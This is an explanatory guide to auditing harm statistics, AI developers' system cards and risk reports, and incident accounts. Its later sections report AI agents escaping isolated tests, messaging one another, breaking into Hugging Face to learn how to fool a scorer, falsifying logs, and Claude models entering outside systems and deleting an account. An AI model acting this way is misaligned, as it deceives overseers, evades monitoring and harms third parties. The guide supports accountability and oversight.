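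Rates per person-year can also obscure the true risk of certain drug reactions, as Paterson (1995) warned in *Events per person year*. Suppose a reaction affects ten of 1,000 patients in their first month and nobody after that. If the investigators follow everyone for five years, they can report two reactions per 1,000 person-years, although one patient in 100 had the reaction.

Leaving out the people who dropped out can also make a harm look rare. In a hypothetical programme, 200 people start and 50 leave early. Three of the 150 who finish are harmed, and so are 12 of those who leave. The rate is 2% among finishers but 7.5% among everyone who started. If the report gives no outcomes for the 50 who left, the reader can still calculate that the rate among all 200 is at least 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%, if none of the 50 were harmed, and at most 53 ÷ 200 = 26.5%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is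 likely, but the range is too wide to treat 2% as a reliable estimate for everyone who started.

The opposite error is to count people whom nobody checked. Circumcision programmes usually divide adverse events by the number of clients who came to a follow-up visit. ZAZIC's sites reported that 95% had done so, but the visiting experts thought real attendance was lower. Marongwe and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have filled in the expected dates of visits in advance. Each recorded visit that never took place would have added a client to the denominator with no chance of finding an adverse event.

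These calculations work only if the report gives the count and enough information about the denominator to recalculate the rate. If the report gives only a percentage, the reader has to ask what the denominator was.

### Why tests for publication bias seldom help

Researchers have developed many statistical tests for missing results, but mostly to detect exaggerated benefits. The best known is the funnel plot, a graph with a dot for each study. Each dot's horizontal position shows the study's estimated effect, and its vertical position shows the study's precision, with the largest studies at the top. Small studies vary more by chance, so the dots should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

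A funnel plot is no use for a single evaluation. *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues) advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, and even with more the tests often miss real bias. Few harms have ten studies with usable data. When a harm is rare, many studies will have no cases in either group, and so no relative risk to plot. In the rest, one extra case can change both the estimated effect and its precision, which can create asymmetry without any bias.

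The advice on how to read a funnel plot also assumes that authors suppress weak benefits. Sterne and colleagues suggest that publication bias is probably not the explanation if the missing studies would have had highly significant results, or if none of the published studies has a significant result. For harms, the opposite could be true, because authors who want to protect a treatment would suppress the studies with significant harm and publish the others. If every study leaves out the same share of its cases, the plot can look perfectly symmetrical.

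Tests for excess significance compare the number of statistically significant results with the number expected given the studies' size. If 20 studies each have a 30% chance of detecting a benefit, about six should find one, and 15 would be suspicious. Suppressing harms leaves too few significant results, which is much harder to detect. If a harm is so rare that each of 20 studies has only a 5% chance of a significant result, the expected number is one, and there will be none 36% of the time even with complete reporting.

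In *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020) warn that funnel plots cannot diagnose reporting bias, because asymmetry has several other causes. They cite a search that found nearly 100 graphical and statistical methods for detecting or correcting such biases. Researchers have checked few of these methods against cases where the amount of missing evidence was known.

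### Harms that nobody measured

All of these calculations need a number to start from, or at least a reason to expect one, so a reader can't use them to check for a harm nobody thought of. Calculating an expected count requires a named event with a known background rate, and the Copas method requires at least one study that reported the harm.

If a programme with 200 participants reports no harms, and its staff notice one case in 100, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 3 ÷ (200 × 0.01), or 150%. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out. If staff notice none of the cases that occur, adding participants will not lower the bound.

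## Checking an AI developer's system cards and risk reports

AI developers seldom publish a plan for their safety tests before running them, so readers rarely have one to compare with the system card or risk report. Readers can use other documents instead, but these are weaker checks because the developer can rewrite them.

### Substitutes for a protocol

The closest substitute is a safety framework, in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. According to METR's *Updates* page (2026), the list includes those of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

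In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that the third version of Anthropic's framework calls for a risk report every three to six months, with threat models, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Because Anthropic can change the framework at any time, he reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anyone using a framework as a protocol should therefore save a dated copy of the version in force when the tests began.

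The previous system card shows which tests the developer is able to run. If a test disappears, the developer should explain why. Some reasons are good, such as every new model getting nearly full marks, but others are weaker. In a forum post, Mahajan criticised Anthropic for basing most of its assessment of Claude Opus 5's biological risks on qualitative judgement instead of running the remaining tests. He argued that extra training in biology could have made Opus 5 more useful to a weapon-maker than Mythos, another Anthropic model, even if Opus 5 was worse at programming. This is one critic's reading, but the objection is sound because a result for one skill is a poor substitute for a test of another.

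Public commitments vary in how easily a reader can check them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes two. OpenAI said it would publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing a model, and a reader can check whether it published each of these. Anthropic said it would release "key information", apart from sensitive details, which almost any document would satisfy. Anthropic (2026) also has a web page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers both the commitments it has kept and those it has not.

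### A matrix for two risk reports

A reader can build an outcome matrix from these documents by listing every threat, threshold and test that appears in any of them and marking each as kept, dropped, redefined or added in the latest report. The last column gives the developer's reason for the change or its effect on the conclusion.

The example below compares Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026, which cover its models in general. The same method works for successive system cards. Most of the entries come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). "Misalignment" here means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its developer or a reasonable observer would object to.

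| Item | February | August | Change | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment | Very low | Low | Kept, with a higher rating | Models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain |
| Threshold for novel weapons | AI that can "significantly help" threat actors | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Redefined | Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold |
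| Biological safeguards on platforms used by contractors | Not considered | An eleven-month gap | Added | Anthropic now rates the risk in February as low, not very low |
| Automation of AI research | Risk very low | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | Threshold reworded | Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements |

The second row deserves the most suspicion. Anthropic says that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors, which comes close to the old wording of the threshold. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. The old wording was vague, and there may have been good reason to change it. Still, this is equivalent to changing a trial's main outcome, and the remedy is likewise to report the result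 under both definitions.

The first row shows a change in the other direction. Anthropic raised the rating although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The matrix has no row for cyberattacks because the August report leaves them out of its core threat models. Zvi found this odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone would not be catastrophic enough. The omission is odder still because cybersecurity tests were the reason for the higher misalignment rating.

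### The STREAM standard

A matrix can show that a test is present but not whether the developer has said enough about it. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, is a checklist for this. It covers written tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though most of it would suit other subjects. Its questions fall into six groups:

- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, what score would rule that danger in or out, and an example question.
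- **Construction:** how many questions there are, who wrote the marking scheme, and how well the markers agree.
- **Model:** the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best performance out of it.
- **Results:** typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test, and who they were.
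- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what would have proved it wrong, whether it wrote that down in advance, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

The questions about interpretation are the part of STREAM closest to a requirement for a protocol. A developer that states in advance which score would change its conclusion cannot easily move the threshold later.

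McCaslin and colleagues also discuss selective testing and disclosure. A developer may report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. In ordinary capability tests, companies have tried several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their model with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues think similar problems could arise in safety testing.

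The checklist covers the first of these problems with a question about which safeguards were on. But it has no question about whether the developer ran other tests and left them out. A developer could run ten tests, describe the three most reassuring ones perfectly and still get full marks. STREAM is a standard for describing tests, so readers also need the matrix.

### Harms that developers seldom list

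Neither tool helps with a harm that appears in none of the developer's documents, so readers also need a list of harms from outside sources. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks in developers' model cards with 967 risks from the research literature and 869 real incidents, mostly taken from news reports. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model.

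Of some 461,000 cards, 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, and most of these just kept the website's template. Removing copies left 2,672 cards with original text, which described 2,863 different risks.

Developers mostly wrote about technical limitations, safety problems and bias, which accounted for more than half of the real incidents. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15%. So the developers' lists matched the incidents better. But both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents.

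News reports are a biased sample because a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a slow change in how people work. The cards date from July 2024 or earlier, and hobbyists wrote many of them, so the percentages are weak evidence about the long system cards of leading developers. The matrix should include rows for fraud and manipulation, whether or not the developer's framework covers them.

A popular model doesn't necessarily have a thorough card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the same website in January 2026. Three quarters had fields on safety, but these often contained only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. A warning that vague can't be wrong, and readers can't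 learn from it how often the harm occurs.

The larger developers do not supply that information either. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations' models. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI, but not how common harms or serious incidents are. Developers report some security incidents and child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. The improving usage data can supply the denominator for a rate of harm, but most of the harm counts needed to calculate one are missing.

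Anthropic has published a count and a denominator for one kind of event, decisions by its internal AI agents that a monitoring system blocked. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than a billion decisions in August and that the system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Some of these were probably harmless, and the figure leaves out anything the monitor missed. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

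### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The best evidence on whether risk reports leave things out comes from METR, because Anthropic lets it see material that the public cannot. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. However, METR depends on developers for access to their models and data, and it warned in 2025 that its review practices would not stop a developer that set out to game them. Its 2026 reviews reached quite different conclusions from one another, so a single pass or fail would misrepresent them.

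#### March: clear evidence, disputed reasoning

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but disagreed with the reasoning in several places. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

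This complaint concerns under-ascertainment, not selective reporting, because Anthropic had described what it found but may not have looked well enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a revised version, also called the evidence generally clear.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was more confident in this partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

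#### May: an unsupported conclusion

The February risk report argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought showed little because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

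METR also found that, in presenting the survey results, Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no". The error was small, but it favoured the reassuring conclusion, and one answer can matter in a small survey.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, even with Anthropic's planned corrections. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field.

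#### November: acceleration understated

METR reviewed two sections of the August risk report. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR's October review of the misalignment section questioned the methods but accepted that the risk was low. Its November review of the section on automated research was harsher. After reading the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL.

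This verdict comes closest of these to a finding of selective reporting, because reviewers who had seen the fuller record said the public version gave too low an impression. It does not establish why the public version did so. Anthropic may have chosen the wording because of the results, or its staff may have read ambiguous data more cautiously than METR did.

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on 11 weeks of access. The estimates that Anthropic had published over the year are hard to compare with it, because they measure different things:

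| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its Mythos model | Productivity of staff | 4 times |
| August risk report | Speed of research | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's automation index, August | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Speed-up | 1.7 times |
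| METR, November | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The two system cards and METR's estimate are the most comparable. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the figure for Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Leaving out models can distort a rate, as leaving out sites can.

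The fourfold figure is much less reliable. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it is very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. By October, staff were saying in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. People can write code much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

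METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so they probably weren't looking for a dramatic result.

A figure of 1.9 also does not contradict the August report's "not yet twice as fast". The confidence interval includes values above and below two, and METR had data from later months. The case that Anthropic understated the acceleration depends on METR's reading of the internal record, little of which is public.

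### What a redaction statement can do

When a developer has the right to redact METR's work before publication, METR publishes a statement on whether the developer did so and whether the conclusions depend on the removed information. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Readers who trust METR then know that they are seeing nearly all the relevant evidence.

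The practice goes back at least to 2025, when Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer needs both versions, not just the public one, to judge each deletion.

The statement of November 2026 was far less reassuring. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress and a detailed description of the data METR had used. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that most of the reasoning behind this number is missing. Anthropic had also withheld a few pieces of information from METR because it considered them too sensitive.

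METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In its statement, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are therefore a bigger problem than they would be if the data had clearly supported one conclusion, since an honest summary would then have been nearly as good as the data. Outsiders need to see the data when experts disagree about what they mean.

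### The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards

The August report also shows that a developer can disclose a serious failure of its own. Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors had recruited the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

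None of this appeared in the February report, which Anthropic published while the gap was open. The company had not thought of the platforms as a source of risk, so the omission was under-ascertainment. Comparing the report with a framework or an earlier report would not have revealed it.

Anthropic then used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

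This is a decent search, but the red-teaming transcripts are its weak point. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 transcripts is compatible with a problem in up to about 10% of the set they were drawn from. Anthropic says in its report that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and harmful questions from such a person would have looked like ordinary work. Reading the other 348 transcripts would not take long. The search's reliability also depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

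Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also said that finding the gap made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, which is a correct inference that few organisations make publicly.

### A model that checks the report about itself

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model could read internal documents, code and some staff messages, and its check took 24 minutes.

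Claude began by noting its conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic printed the criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

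The criticisms are valuable because they come from a comparison with internal records, which no outside reader could make, and because Anthropic accepted them. Without the review, the public would not know how informative the redacted incident was.

The favourable verdict is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. The report is also partly about whether Claude models can be trusted, and a model that was hiding its aims would have a reason to approve a report if the staff who wrote it hadn't noticed. Even an honest model may have the same blind spots as the staff who trained it.

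Nobody knows how many omissions such a review misses, but Anthropic could measure this by removing 20 known problems from a draft and counting how many the model notices. A clean review would be much better evidence that a report is complete if the model found 18 of them than if it found five. People outside the company could run the same test and choose the omissions. The review also has to happen early enough for staff to act on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for this one. METR's reviews came two to three months later.

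### The case for withholding

Developers' most widely accepted reason for withholding information is that it could be misused. A full set of questions about making a pathogen, with model answers, would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and recommend that the developer give such details to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. The risk of misuse justifies withholding recipes and working attacks, but not how many tests the developer ran, whether a model passed, or whether a safeguard was off last year. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a gap in its own safeguards once it had closed it.

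Anthropic gave a different reason for the November redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

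This is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help rivals. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have had a commercial reason to keep these details secret even if they posed no danger. As AI speeds up research more, the problem gets worse, but the evidence also becomes more valuable to competitors, which strengthens the argument for secrecy and means the public will see less of it. Protecting trade secrets can justify hiding methods from rivals, but not from everyone. Zvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would give somebody other than METR a chance to check it.

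Developers can also argue that they are punished for openness. Anthropic's disclosure led to headlines about bioweapon filters, while The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A reader who counted published failures would rank Anthropic below companies that had published none. This gives developers an incentive to keep quiet, though not every reader penalises disclosure. Zvi's opinion of Anthropic improved moderately after the August report, on the assumption that the company was not hiding anything worse.

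Anthropic is not the only developer to publish unwelcome findings. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Zvi describes the system card for OpenAI's Astra model as full of warning signs. But a candid system card does not prove that the company acted on its findings. David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra card, later resigned and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough.

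If companies are punished for openness, requiring silent companies to publish is a better remedy than exempting the open ones. Meanwhile, comparisons between two developers should cover only the harms that both have looked for and reported. Where a company has published nothing about a safeguard, the entry in the matrix should be "unknown" rather than zero.

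## Checking an AI developer's account of its own incident

An incident report is often easier to check than a system card because other people may write about the same event. The harmed organisation may publish its own account, outside investigators may add another, and the developer may revise its first version. Readers can then look for facts that appear in one account but not in another.

Such a gap can have an innocent cause. Developers often publish within days, before they know much, and some details should stay private. Two cases from the summer of 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, include gaps of each kind.

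### Six accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own, and updated its announcement on 28 and 29 July.

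Hugging Face then released a detailed timeline, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 23-page report. Elastic, a security company, dates the timeline to 27 July, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates it to 29 July. The earlier date is more likely because OpenAI linked to the timeline in its 28 July update.

OpenAI staff gave a talk about the breach at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

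In the table, an agent is one running copy of a model, and the scorer is the program that marks the agents' answers. A dash means the point is not established, not that the account leaves it out.

| Account | Scale | Motive | Early warnings | Affected parties | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | More than 17,000 recorded events | None given | None | Itself, with effects on customers still under review | Whose model it was |
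| OpenAI, 21 July, with updates | "Unprecedented", but no number of agents | To get the test's solutions | None | Hugging Face and, from 28 July, four accounts on four other services | The events of May and June |
| Hugging Face, late July | More than 17,000 events | – | – | Itself | – |
| OpenAI's talk, 5 August | – | – | Agents exchanging messages since May | Hugging Face, OpenAI and an unnamed storage service | – |
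| OpenAI's report, 26 August | 41 Hugging Face production workers and four private code repositories | To find solutions | Activity in May, an alert on 27 June and a compromise found on 5 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI and users of two other services | Number of agents, the prompt, and why staff let the tests continue in June |
| METR and Redwood, 26 August | About 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack | To learn how the scorer worked and fool it | Brief account of 26 June to 7 July | Hugging Face and a user of another service | OpenAI's response, its safeguards and the models' training, all out of scope |

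Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the agents' messages that staff had shown at the talk. The report does quote one short message from May, in which an agent asks others for a file. Hugging Face's timeline includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, so an outside engineer can check more of it than of OpenAI's report.

### When the warning signs became public

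OpenAI described an escape from "a highly isolated environment" in its post of 21 July, but reported on 26 August that the isolation had been failing for about two months.

In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and some agents reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed examples of both around 26 May. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about them.

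On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test that the models would take in July, and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

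OpenAI mentioned none of these warnings on 21 July or in its two updates. The public learnt about the activity in May from the talk on 5 August. OpenAI gave its written account of the June alert on 26 August, 60 days after the alert and 36 days after the first post. (A later section covers whether the law required it to disclose any of this.)

The June alert also weakens one of the report's more reassuring claims, that OpenAI's new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A tool had already alerted staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue.

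The first post was also misleading about who detected the attack. After describing how a model had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the later report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that started OpenAI's own investigation came on 19 July and concerned later activity on OpenAI's systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, after they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised some of them. The first post did acknowledge that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

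Readers should keep early versions of a developer's account, because a later one can leave out facts that an earlier one included. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. Its final report describes two of the four and does not repeat the total.

In its 28 July update, OpenAI also reassured readers that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to break into Hugging Face. In August it added that a different internal model had regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, although its later training was different and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The July statement was true, but readers worried about the next release would also have wanted to know about this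 model.

A reader looking for a pattern also had to find a separate announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described, the day before its first post, pausing a pre-release model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### Two explanations of the motive

OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face hardly changed between July and August. OpenAI said they wanted to cheat on the test by finding the solutions. METR reached a different conclusion after studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got in the wrong way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to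 learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not checking the transcripts for this, and the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

This difference matters to anyone who uses automated checks to supervise AI, because stealing answers spoils a test, whereas attacking another company to learn how to deceive a grader threatens the checks themselves. OpenAI discloses that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs to fool the grader, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their tasks. But OpenAI does not present this deception as the reason for the attack.

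The two reports also seem to disagree about whether the tampering worked. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified part of the record. All were small, obvious tests of the technique. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the ones METR received. However, METR thought a grader would probably have used transcripts like its own. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because both investigations relied heavily on these records.

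METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI saw several drafts of METR's. It saw a heavily revised draft on 19 August, so it had a week to address these differences.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Three days after the first post, Fortune (2026) reported that critics wanted more detail from OpenAI, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the breach, saying the company was still investigating.

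METR and Redwood did answer the question about the agents' reasoning, under terms that they published:

- **Dates:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts that the investigators read were from 7 July or later.
- **Questions:** The two sides agreed on seven. OpenAI asked for one of them, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.
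- **Exclusions:** The investigators did not examine the events in May, the compromise of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, the models' training, the safeguards or OpenAI's response.
- **Time and access:** Three people spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.
- **Money:** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.
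- **Redaction:** The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it also commented on the drafts.

METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. For example, METR's private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others.

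OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period to be examined and controlled what the public could read. The period excludes the warning signs in May. It includes the alert of 27 June, but OpenAI's handling of that alert was out of scope. A redaction statement cannot make up for these omissions, because it covers only what the investigators found in what they were permitted to examine.

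Their independence is also open to question. METR admits in a footnote that it relies on developers' cooperation and did not want to discourage other developers from seeking outside investigations. It says such considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It doesn't list those calls, so readers cannot tell whether they affected minor wording or the prominence of a finding.

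In its defence, METR says that it stands by its substantive claims, and that companies will share less about such incidents if doing so only brings them trouble. It also says that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered its questions and provided more data when asked. The report itself partly supports this defence, because a company that wanted a flattering report would be unlikely to have chosen one that contradicted its account of the motive and found falsified records.

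METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it enough data. By the end of its first visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On its second visit, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

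OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR could identify the likely author of 99. METR learned only at this stage that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the report would have lacked one of its main findings, even if nobody had meant to hide it.

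One remaining weakness is that METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). METR found no case of the model lying but could not rule it out. METR also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been deceptive.

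METR's report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but it contains little about how OpenAI handled the warnings before that.

### Anthropic's first report and its revision

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after the search began. On 9 September it published a longer assessment that changed several of the findings.

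| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Explanation | Mainly an operational failure | Misalignment as well |
| Worst known damage at one company | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data | Also a deleted user account |
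| The model that stopped by itself | A hopeful sign | Stopped in only 5.5% of replays |

#### The search and the count

The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. It missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff noticed only in August while gathering material for METR. One of these transcripts contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

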